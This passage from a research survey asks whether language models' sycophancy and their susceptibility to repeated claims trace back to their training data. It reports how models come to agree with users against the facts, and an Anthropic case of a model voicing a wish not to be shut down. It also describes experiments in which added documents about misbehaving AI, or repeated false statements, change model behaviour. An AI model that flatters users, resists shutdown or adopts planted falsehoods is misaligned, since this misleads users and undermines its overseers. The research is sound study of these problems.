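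### Scoring training data by an internal direction

Once researchers have identified a stage, they still need to find out which of its data matter. Yang and colleagues tried to measure this using the model's internal activity. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and completed each one twice, once with the answer letter that agreed with the user and once with the other letter. They then averaged the difference in activity between the two versions at a chosen layer and used the result as a direction for sycophancy, much as Bertolazzi and colleagues had found one for truth.

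To check it, they added the direction to the models' activity while the models answered new questions. Another model rated their sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3.

They then ran training examples through each model and calculated a score for each example $x$:

$$s(x) = (\bar{a}(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat{v}$$

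Here $\bar{a}(x)$ is the average internal activity over the example's text, $\mu$ is the average over the sampled training data, and $\hat{v}$ is the sycophancy direction scaled to length 1. A positive score means the example activates the direction more than average training text does.

In SmolLM3, fine-tuning and preference data had the same average score (0.025). Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052), while fine-tuning data scored higher in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001). Yang and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning exposed the models to more sycophancy in total, because they saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets.

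Those datasets raise doubts about what the score measures. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of math word problems about invented people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows, and solving them involves no flattery. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring text often contains named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a personal or friendly tone. They also found that adding a lot of the direction made models say "Agree" even when agreeing with the user meant answering "Disagree". For Tülu 3, the dataset ranking correlated only weakly (0.18) with the ranking obtained using its base model's direction.

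Using the score to compare the two stages is also questionable, because preference training learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so that difference matters more than the data's average score. Preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three models. Comparing the numbers of examples is also inconclusive, because one example can have different effects in different kinds of training. When Blank and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on OLMo 3's preferred answers, without the rejected ones, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as in preference training.

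Any method that scores examples one at a time can miss a weak pattern spread over a whole dataset. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in OLMo 3's preference data in which a user corrected a fact, and none contained sycophantic agreement. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a separate method had linked to sycophancy had little effect. The sycophancy came from the contrast between two models' answers, which is not clearly visible in any single pair.

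### From a stage to a body of text

Knowing the stage at which an effect appears helps researchers test a corpus explanation mainly by reducing the amount of text they have to examine. If a model gives in to objections only after post-training, they can start with its fine-tuning and preference data. OLMo 3 has about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples and 260,000 preference pairs, far less text than the roughly six trillion tokens in its pretraining mix. Deference to a claim in the prompt is harder to trace because researchers have to search the pretraining text.

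The text that causes the effect may also come from outside the training stage where the effect appears. Other models wrote many of the fine-tuning answers in these datasets, and those models had already gone through preference training. A model could therefore learn earlier raters' preferences during supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

An effect may also appear without example answers for the model to imitate. The last stage of OLMo 3's training raised agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, although its published data contain only prompts and rewards. The model learned from its own attempts at tasks with checkable results, so the increase may be a side effect of the behavior those rewards reinforced.

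None of these studies tested whether repetition makes a statement seem truer. A researcher could test this on the OLMo 3 checkpoints by comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false" after a statement, with and without an earlier copy of the statement in the prompt. This would avoid asking a base model for a rating. If the effect appeared in the base model, researchers would know to look for its source in the pretraining text, but not which passages were responsible.

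## Searching and changing the training text

According to a corpus explanation, a model responds to influence because its training text contains traces of people responding to influence. To test this, researchers can search the text for such traces, estimate which documents shaped a particular answer, or change the text and retrain the model. A search takes seconds and retraining can take thousands of hours of computing, but only retraining directly tests whether the text causes the effect.

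### Exact search over trillions of tokens

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position to the end of the text. The string "aabaca" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The suffix array lists their starting positions in that order.

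All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the software only has to find the first and the last. For the phrase "a", these are the first and fourth entries, which gives a count of four. Each comparison halves the part of the list still to be searched, so a little over 40 comparisons are enough to find the first or last occurrence in a list of five trillion entries. The index takes seven bytes per token, and the software counts a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

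*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of index to connect a model's replies to its training text. For OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the system covers all 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. It first finds the longest passages in the reply that also occur word for word in the training text. It keeps those made up of the rarest tokens, at most 23 passages for a reply of average length. Then it retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The process takes about four and a half seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the reply.

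For the repetition effect, exact search is most useful for checking the test materials. A researcher can count how often the Slateford Aqueduct appears in the training text and check whether the text describes the illusory truth experiments. This works only for models whose developers have published their training text.

Exact search works poorly when the wording has changed even slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than another method did. Paraphrasing interrupts matches in the same way.

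### Why influence on readers is hard to search for

Someone may read the same rumour in ten posts and then state it as fact in a post of their own. Even if the training text contains all eleven posts, nothing in the last one shows that repetition convinced its writer. Some people do write that they had heard something so often that they assumed it was true, but they can word this in many ways, and they may be explaining why they were wrong.

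Even a complete collection of such passages would not establish the pattern. The corpus explanation requires that people in the text accept repeated claims more often than claims they have heard once:

$$P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{repeated}) > P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{heard once})$$

Even a large number of passages in which people believed a repeated rumour would be weak evidence that the training text links repetition to belief. Researchers would also need to count the passages in which people rejected one, and make the same two counts for claims heard once. A search engine cannot produce these counts because acceptance can be described in many different words. Griffin and colleagues saw no way to show that a corpus lacks a trace of influence except by training a network on it.

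Comment threads under news articles may be a better source, because they keep the message and the reaction together. A language model could label each article by whom it blames and each comment by whether the reader accepts the article's forecast. The researcher could then compare acceptance across articles, much as Bos and colleagues compared their readers. But commenters choose what they read and whether to reply, so any difference could reflect who comments rather than what persuades them. A model trained to predict the text would learn the difference whatever its cause.

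### Estimating the influence of a document

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. They don't require the document and the answer to share any words. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard formula. For a training document $z$ and a measured quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of an answer, the influence is

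$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the document, and each $\nabla$ is a gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes with each weight. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The negative gradient of the loss is the change in the weights that would make the document more probable. The inverse of $H$ shrinks this change in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The gradient of $f$ then converts the result into a change in the answer.

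A network with a single weight gives a simple example. If the document pulls the weight upwards with a strength of 0.4, the curvature is 2, and $f$ rises by 3 for each unit increase in the weight, the influence is 3 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.6. Adding one more copy of the document to a training set of $N$ documents would raise $f$ by about $0.6/N$. If the other documents made the curvature ten times larger, the rise would be a tenth as large.

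For a network with billions of weights, $H$ is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. Because it estimates the effect of a small change to one document at a time, it can miss the combined effect of a group of documents.

In 2023, Anthropic applied the method to models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, producing the first results for large models. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* describes a reply in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, they concerned survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AI systems. A small share of the data accounted for most of the influence,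 but no single passage accounted for much of it. If this also holds for responses to persuasion, researchers are unlikely to find a single document that explains them. These results are estimates of what retraining would do, because Anthropic considered repeated retraining too expensive.

### Whether the estimates find the right text

Researchers have since checked such estimates against models whose training text they controlled. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that a model got right only when trained with those sentences, which had evidently made the difference. A good method for estimating influence should rank those sentences as the most influential.

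For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. For "The boy hurt himself", it was 30%, whereas BM25, which only matches words, found sentences with the right pattern every time. Many of the highly ranked sentences without the pattern were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

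Traces of persuasion are probably spread over many documents, which makes them harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured this effect by fine-tuning a model on invented facts. TRAK, an established method, found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when fifty documents taught each fact in different words.

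Part of the problem is that the usual gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so a token the model predicts with 99% probability contributes only 1% of what it otherwise would. Such tokens may be the ones that state the fact. Averaging over the whole document dilutes the evidence further. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and the data. However, a few tokens in these documents contained the answer, and a story about somebody who slowly comes to believe a rumour may have no such tokens.

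### Whether changing influential text changes the model

A document can rank highly as influential without being useful to remove. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents ranked as most influential reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some documents had scored highly because of common function words or isolated odd tokens. When the researchers instead targeted about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

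Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with ranking fine-tuning data when they studied how often four models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to encourage or discourage this most. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in these examples, either to decline or to answer, shifted behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The ranking therefore identified examples where new answers would have a large effect, but it did not show that the original answers had caused the behaviour, which is what a corpus explanation needs to establish.

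The quantity $f$ can also describe a trait instead of one particular answer. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) measured how training examples affect a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as sycophancy. They ranked the examples by this effect in four fine-tuning datasets, half of which consisted of bad advice, insecure code or similar material. Retraining the models without the highest-ranked examples weakened the trait, and training only on the most influential examples strengthened it.

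A faster version multiplies the model's internal activity on each example by the direction. It took 57 seconds per thousand examples instead of 1,170, with competitive results in many of the tests. Yang and colleagues scored the training data of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 in nearly the same way. This method doesn't account for what the model would have written anyway, so it can give a high score to examples that teach the model nothing new.

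Most of these methods are practical for fine-tuning data, which has a manageable number of examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applied them to OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, but searched only the fine-tuning data. If a model's response to repetition came from pretraining, that search would not find its source.

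### Changing the text and training again

Griffin and colleagues proposed a more direct test for their news study, which is to change the relevant text in the corpus, train a model on the result and see whether the framing effect changes. Deleting every passage that blames politicians for economic trouble would also change what the model associates with the word "politician", so a weaker framing effect would support the meaning explanation as much as the corpus explanation. A test of the corpus explanation would keep those passages and delete the ones in which such accusations persuade people. It would also need a second model trained on a corpus with an equal amount of other political text removed, because any large deletion might change the ratings.

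Deleting text tests whether an effect depends on it, while adding text tests whether it is enough to produce the effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did both to test whether a model's behaviour as an AI assistant depends on how its training text describes AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they replaced most text about AI with other documents. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The models then chose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often they chose the unsafe action before any post-training.

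| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The content of pretraining text can change how a model behaves in situations the text does not describe. The difference between the first and last models remained after identical post-training. But the model that had read more about badly behaved AI became safer than the unchanged one after post-training, so an effect in a base model may reverse. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and the reported margins of error cover variation between prompt wordings, not between repeated training runs.

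A weaker effect after deletion would be good evidence for a corpus explanation, but an unchanged effect would be poor evidence against one. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the tested facts. A second model was trained without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact and without many that mentioned only one, but it still got about 400 of those 660 right. Models can apparently learn a good deal from indirect evidence, so a model might also learn how people respond to repetition even if its training text never describes that response.

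### Repeating false claims during training

The retraining experiment closest to the illusory truth effect repeats claims in the training text instead of the prompt. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on many differently worded statements about 52 items, such as the capital of France. They varied the share of statements that gave a false answer, such as Marseille. With 10% false statements, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% with equal numbers of true and false statements, and to more than 55% with 90% or more false statements.

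This shows that repetition during training can replace a fact the model already knew, but it does little to explain why a statement repeated in a prompt seems truer. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its text, so a model that is trained on "Marseille" often enough will learn to write it, whether or not the text links repetition with truth. A test of the corpus explanation would have to add text that shows people responding to repetition, then use statements on topics that text doesn't cover.

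### Training on reactions that express one belief

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this design, although it covers beliefs about the self, not persuasion. It starts from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes, among other things, a person's immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they remember and how they explain events. If a model trained only on the immediate thoughts also changes in the other respects, it has learned more than the sentences it was trained on.

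The researchers tested six beliefs in ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. The beliefs were being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, so only the reactions differed. The researchers trained a separate small set of added weights for each belief in each model.

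They tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. The situations fell into eight levels, such as immediate thoughts, coping and memory. The main analysis used the five levels that the training questions had not covered.

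Wu and colleagues considered what a model might learn from this training. Each possibility predicts a different change at those five levels. The predictions here are for a model trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable.

| What the model learns | Expected change at the untrained levels |
|---|---|
| Association: the wording of the reactions | No consistent direction |
| Register: a generally negative way of speaking | "Incapable", "worthless" and "unlovable" replies all become more common |
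| Belief: being incapable | "Incapable" replies gain more than the other negative replies |

Before training, models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average, which is chance. After training, they chose the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time at the levels they were not trained on, up 14 to 24 percentage points. When a model chose a reply with the same positive or negative tone as its training, that reply expressed the trained belief 46 to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% that a change of tone alone would produce. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones. The clinicians had also confused these two more than any other pair of negative beliefs.

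A generally gloomy or cheerful register could still explain between a third and a half of the shift. The researchers split the added weights into a part specific to each belief, a part that distinguished negative from positive beliefs and a part common to all six. Without the belief-specific part, 8.9 of the 23.1 points of the shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.9 of 19.4 in Qwen3-8B and 8.3 of 17.5 in Gemma-4-E4B.

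### Controls for shared wording

The models could have chosen replies that resembled their training sentences. None of the 576 replies in the questionnaire appeared in the training text, and only 1.7% shared a sequence of five words with it. Resemblance did matter in Llama-3.1-8B, where the third of items whose matching reply most resembled the training text shifted by 39 points, but the third with the least resemblance still shifted by 15. In six models, removing the most similar situations and replies changed the estimates by at most 2.2 points. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't reproduce the shift.

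The models also changed on tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. On factual questions that both groups could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on "capable", though only 4 of the 343 training sentences for "incapable" contained that phrase. Results on social influence were mixed. Training on "incapable" rather than "capable" made Llama-3.1-8B change its answers after an objection 11 to 47 percentage points more often, depending on the training run, but made practically no difference in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It had no clear effect on whether any of the three models conformed to a user's wrong answer.

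One check weakens the claim that the models acquired a belief in Beck's sense. The researchers measured how probable each reply was after the bare prompt "Say something." and subtracted this from its score in the questionnaire. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 6.1 points of the shift remained, and the trained belief no longer stood out from the other beliefs with the same tone. Training had mostly made certain kinds of reply more probable in any situation, whereas Beck's theory concerns how people interpret particular events.

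### The same sentences presented differently

If models only learned which words tend to follow one another, the format of the training sentences should matter little. Wu and colleagues trained three models on the same reactions in four formats. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were typical.

| Presentation of the reactions | Shift at the untrained levels |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies in a conversation | 22.0 points |
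| The thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 points |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

Llama learned to predict the sentences about equally well in all four formats, so poorer learning does not seem to explain the worksheet's smaller effect. First-person wording does not explain it either, because the thought record used the first person and still had less effect than the report about Sam. The formats differ in several other ways, but the model's role as the speaker seems to matter. The training also changed the models' judgments about other people by similar amounts, so they may have learned something broader than "a belief about the self".

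The middle rows are the most relevant to a corpus explanation. Pretraining text mostly reports what other people think, and an effect learned from such reports might be weaker than one learned from example answers in post-training. Pretraining text also mixes the reactions of people with very different beliefs. Wu and colleagues found that replacing some of the training sentences with ones expressing other beliefs made the effect less specific than replacing them with neutral ones.

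### Copying and generalising from text

These results are evidence against the simplest corpus explanation, that a model repeats phrases it has read, because the models changed in ways that their few hundred training sentences did not describe. But the text still caused the changes, since the training events and questions were identical and only the reactions differed. So "parrot" is a misleading name even where a corpus explanation is correct.

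The wider pattern probably came from earlier training. When the researchers described the belief in the prompt instead of training the models on it, the models' choices shifted in a similar way, and 14 of 16 effects on behaviour reappeared. The models had apparently already learned something about how people who feel incapable tend to act, possibly from pretraining text about such people. The reactions may then have made the models more likely to act like them. If responses to persuasion work the same way, the passages that teach a model how gullible people behave could be different from those that lead it to write like a gullible person.

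The experiment does not show that this happens. A few hundred sentences, repeated for up to eight rounds of training, are a much more concentrated influence than passages scattered among trillions of tokens. A belief about the self is also a lasting tendency rather than a response to new input.

To adapt this experiment to persuasion, researchers could train two copies of a model on brief reactions to the same events, one on reactions from people who accept what they keep hearing and the other on reactions from people who distrust it. They would then run the repetition test on both copies with new statements and all four rating scales. If repetition raised truth ratings more in the first copy than in the second, with no such difference on the other scales, text about credulous people would be enough to strengthen the illusory truth effect. To find out whether such text produced the effect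 in an existing model, researchers would still have to remove it from that model's corpus and train the model again.

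## Testing for a dependence the training text does not contain

Deleting passages from a real corpus cannot show that a regularity is accidental, because the model could have learned it from indirect evidence in the remaining text. Griffin and colleagues compare an accidental regularity to a hallucination that the model imposes on the text it writes. To show that a regularity is accidental, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour with the statistics of its training text, which is easiest when they have written that text themselves.

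### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers use the word "spurious" for two problems. Often they mean that the training data contain a correlation that doesn't hold in the world, and that the model has learned it correctly. If people online call repeated claims true more often than is warranted, a model that does the same is predicting its text well, and the corpus explanation is right. The other problem, which the accidental explanation requires, is that the model has learned a dependence the text doesn't contain.

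Most work on spurious correlations studies ones already in the data, but in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created one between sentence structure and subject area. They took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from a database derived from Wikipedia, and gave each subject area its own sequence of parts of speech. Every sentence stated only a vague association, for example that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another, so the wording did not reveal the subject area. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples, then asked for the same facts using the subject area's own sentence pattern and one from another area. The table shows the share of correct answers with each pattern.

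| Model | Training wording, usual → other pattern | Key words replaced by antonyms, usual → other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.90 → 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.90 → 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.56 |

Changing the pattern to one with much the same meaning cut accuracy by about half, while reversing the meaning of key words within the usual pattern hardly affected accuracy. But accuracy never exceeded 0.28 when random words filled the pattern, so the pattern alone was not enough.

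The researchers put this correlation in the training text, and the models learned it from there. But the text never presented a fact about a country in the pattern reserved for music or films, so it did not determine how a model should handle that combination. The errors therefore also depend on how the network generalizes, which could create an accidental dependency.

The researchers found similar drops in existing models. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo 2 7B fell from 0.85 to 0.48 and GPT-4o from 0.69 to 0.36, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both kinds of pattern. This evidence is weaker because only OLMo is known to have trained on the data in question, and because the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. A model that was just less accurate with some wordings than others would therefore show a drop too.

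### Where an accidental dependency could come from

The network's architecture could create a dependence that the training text does not contain. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in simplified networks made only of attention layers, the first token gains influence with each layer, whatever its content. This happens because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the first token supplies a third of the information at the last position. After two layers it supplies 61%, and after three 79%, because the later tokens have already absorbed some of it. Many models also encode the distance between tokens in a way that favours recent ones, which works against this effect. An earlier copy of a statement could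 therefore gain or lose influence because of its position, even if the training text gave no reason for it.

The optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, is another possible source of the dependence, because many settings of the weights can fit the same text about equally well. If every repeated statement in a corpus were true and about rivers, a network could link truth to rivers, to repetition or to both, and the text would not favour any of these. Researchers call the preferences that decide such cases inductive biases. Chance can also decide them, because training starts from random weights and uses the documents in a random order.

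Finally, a network may develop a mechanism because it helps predict text, and the mechanism may then affect answers where it doesn't help. Copying is the most plausible candidate for the repetition effect. A word that has already occurred in a document is more likely than usual to occur again, so raising its probability improves the model's predictions. If copying also makes the model more likely to answer "true", that part of the effect could be an accidental by-product of a useful mechanism.

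### Copying as a cause of the repetition effect

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that five models raised the probability of any token that had already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. If the word "Promotion" came before a question about the colour of mangoes, "Promotion" became a more likely answer. Such tokens usually started with a tiny probability, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. The researchers call this contextual entrainment. Unlike the copying done by induction heads, it doesn't require the preceding words to recur.

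*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models. In the six models studied most closely, including a sentence in the prompt raised its log-probability by 2.02 per token, making each token about 7.5 times as probable. Switching off 2 to 4% of the attention heads reduced the rise to 1.11, or a factor of about 3, while switching off random heads changed almost nothing. Putting a false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France" before the question also lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 79.2% to 55.3%.

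None of this yet explains a higher truth rating, because entrainment makes a model more likely to repeat a statement, not to rate it true. If GPT-3 copied the earlier ratings in its prompt, its truth ratings should have moved towards them, rising after an interest rating of 5 and falling after a 2. The ratings Griffin and colleagues collected would be enough to check this. Copying could also produce the internal signal that the fluency account requires.

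Llama-3.1-8B provides some evidence that copying alone is not enough to cause the effect. Its instruction-tuned version showed slightly more entrainment than the average of the six models (2.14), but repetition in a news feed barely raised its truth ratings. Copying could still be necessary in models that do show the effect. To test this, researchers could find the entrainment heads in Gemma-3-4b, switch them off and rerun the news feed experiment.

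Model size matters too, though studies disagree about how. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared models with 111 million to 13 billion weights. As size increased, the boost that a random word received from appearing in the prompt grew from 0.82 to 1.97 logits. The boost for a wrong answer stated in the prompt, such as Munich as the capital of Germany, fell from 9.69 to 2.30. They conclude that larger models copy more readily but are better at filtering out claims that conflict with facts learned in training. Liu and Chu tested newer models and measured whole sentences, and found that the boost for false statements increased slightly with size. If Kukreja and colleagues are right and copying causes the repetition effect, larger models should show a smaller effect for statements that contradict facts they learned in training, but not necessarily for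 obscure ones.

Copying can affect an answer more directly when the answer itself appears in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, product or other entity, one attributed to a government body and the other to a social media user. Most models favoured the government's version. When the researchers repeated the user's table, still attributed to the same user, every model switched to it, and the average preference moved by 30 percentage points. Naming a second user in the heading of a single table moved the average by only 6 points, although a careful reader would give more weight to a second source than to repetition.

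This is hard to justify as updating, but it doesn't show that the dependence is accidental, because the models may have learned from real text that repeated information is usually right. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B to answer as if nothing had been repeated and telling it to consider the sources. Their result doesn't reveal the cause, since the remedy could work whether the original tendency came from the text or from an error.

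Varying the distance between the two copies would help test whether position matters. If distance encodings that favour recent tokens contribute to the effect, it should shrink as more text separates the copies. The effect also tends to be smaller in people after a longer delay, so a model could appear to forget at a human rate without forgetting anything.

A passage can affect whether a model accepts a claim without repeating that claim. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested claims about wind energy after passages on other subjects that neither stated the claims nor gave evidence about them. It reports that all five models became more willing to accept the false claims, and that acceptance rose by 14.22 percentage points more for false claims than for their true counterparts. Copying a statement from the passage cannot explain this. The training text may contain this dependence,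 even though it looks accidental, because passages like these may tend to occur near doubtful claims.

### Building a corpus with known statistics

In an artificial corpus, researchers can set how often "true" follows a repeated statement. Each document could list invented statements, some of them twice, and then label one of them "true" or "false". The researchers would assign labels at random, with one rate of "true" for statements listed once and another for those listed twice, so that topic, length and wording do not predict the label. They would then train a model from scratch on this corpus and test it on statements it has never seen.

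Let $p$ be a frequency in the corpus and $q$ the corresponding probability from the model. The accidental part of the repetition effect is

$$\big[q(\text{true}\mid\text{repeated})-q(\text{true}\mid\text{new})\big]-\big[p(\text{true}\mid\text{repeated})-p(\text{true}\mid\text{new})\big]$$

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | "True" after new statements | "True" after repeated statements | Rise |
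|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Model trained on A | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Corpus B | 50% | 57% | 7 points |
| Model trained on B | 50% | 62% | 12 points |

Both models have a repetition effect of 12 points. In the model trained on corpus A, all 12 points are accidental. In the model trained on corpus B, the training text accounts for 7 points and the other 5 are accidental.

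A single model could have reached 62% by chance, so the researchers should train several with different random seeds. If five runs on corpus A gave 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64%, the cause would be something the runs share, such as the architecture or the optimiser. If they gave 44, 50, 62, 74 and 80%, the average would be the same, but the random seed would determine much of the size of each model's effect and even its direction.

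To test whether copying causes the effect, researchers could train some models on a corpus with added passages in which names and phrases recur, without changing how the word "true" relates to repeated statements. They would train other models on a corpus with equally long passages that lack these recurrences. If only the models trained on the recurring phrases rated repeated statements as truer, the likely cause would be a mechanism that developed for copying.

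*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) made a similar comparison of correct and incorrect mathematics. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would divide the probability equally between the two solutions. Krestnikov trained models of several sizes, using four random seeds for each size. When the errors were random, the models with 86 million weights assigned an average of 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between seeds. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% for solutions of equal length.

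The extra 9 points may not be accidental in the relevant sense, because correct solutions follow rules that apply to many problems and random errors don't. The 50% frequency doesn't capture this regularity in the corpus. Krestnikov designed two experiments to show that models prefer correct solutions because such solutions are easier to compress, but neither supported this explanation. Random labels would remove the most obvious regularities of this kind from a test of the repetition effect.

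The measurement can also create an apparent preference. A random error can take many forms, and a model divides the probability of an error among them. Comparing the correct solution with only the one error in the corpus gave the correct solution 77.6% instead of 59.0%. A study of repetition should likewise add up the probabilities of every permitted way of answering "false". Shorter answers also tend to get more probability. Very small models may be unsuitable, since one with 3.5 million weights, trained without any errors, still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers that were not in its training text.

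An experiment like this would show that a certain kind of network can develop an accidental repetition effect, but not that GPT-3's effect arose the same way, because GPT-3's training text may have contained the link.

### How much chance changes a model

Repeated training runs on real text give some idea of how much chance matters. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 models to add to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. All the models used the same collection of English text. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two runs at the largest size.

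Individual answers varied much more. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Two models trained on the same text can therefore reach the same accuracy while giving different answers to more than a third of the questions.

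Unlike the thousand human volunteers, the thousand simulated participants in the GPT-3 study all came from one training run. Averaging over them could not remove the peculiarities of that run, which may be one reason GPT-3's response varied so much from statement to statement.

Average scores also seem to vary little between seeds in larger models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a 72-run experiment with models of up to 6.2 billion weights, in which the seed changed average benchmark scores by only about 0.2 to 0.5 points. But in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight otherwise identical runs ended up much worse at predicting text than the rest. The researchers separated the runs by quality before measuring the property they were interested in. A study of repetition should do the same, so that nobody can discard a run because its repetition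 effect is inconvenient.

### Whether differences between models point to accident

Bouleimen and colleagues tested four models, and each responded differently to repetition, as one might expect if the effect were an accident of training. But the models also differ in their pretraining text, size and post-training, and any of these could explain the different responses. Bouleimen and colleagues also note that safety measures in large commercial models may suppress human-like biases.

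The differences between models count against one accidental explanation. If the design these models share were enough to produce the effect, they should all show it unless later training removed it, but GPT-5-nano did not show it. The effect could still be an accident of one design or one training run. To explain the difference between Gemma and Llama, chance alone would have to move the average over 100 statements by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. That seems unlikely given how stable benchmark averages are, but nobody has measured how much the repetition effect varies between seeds.

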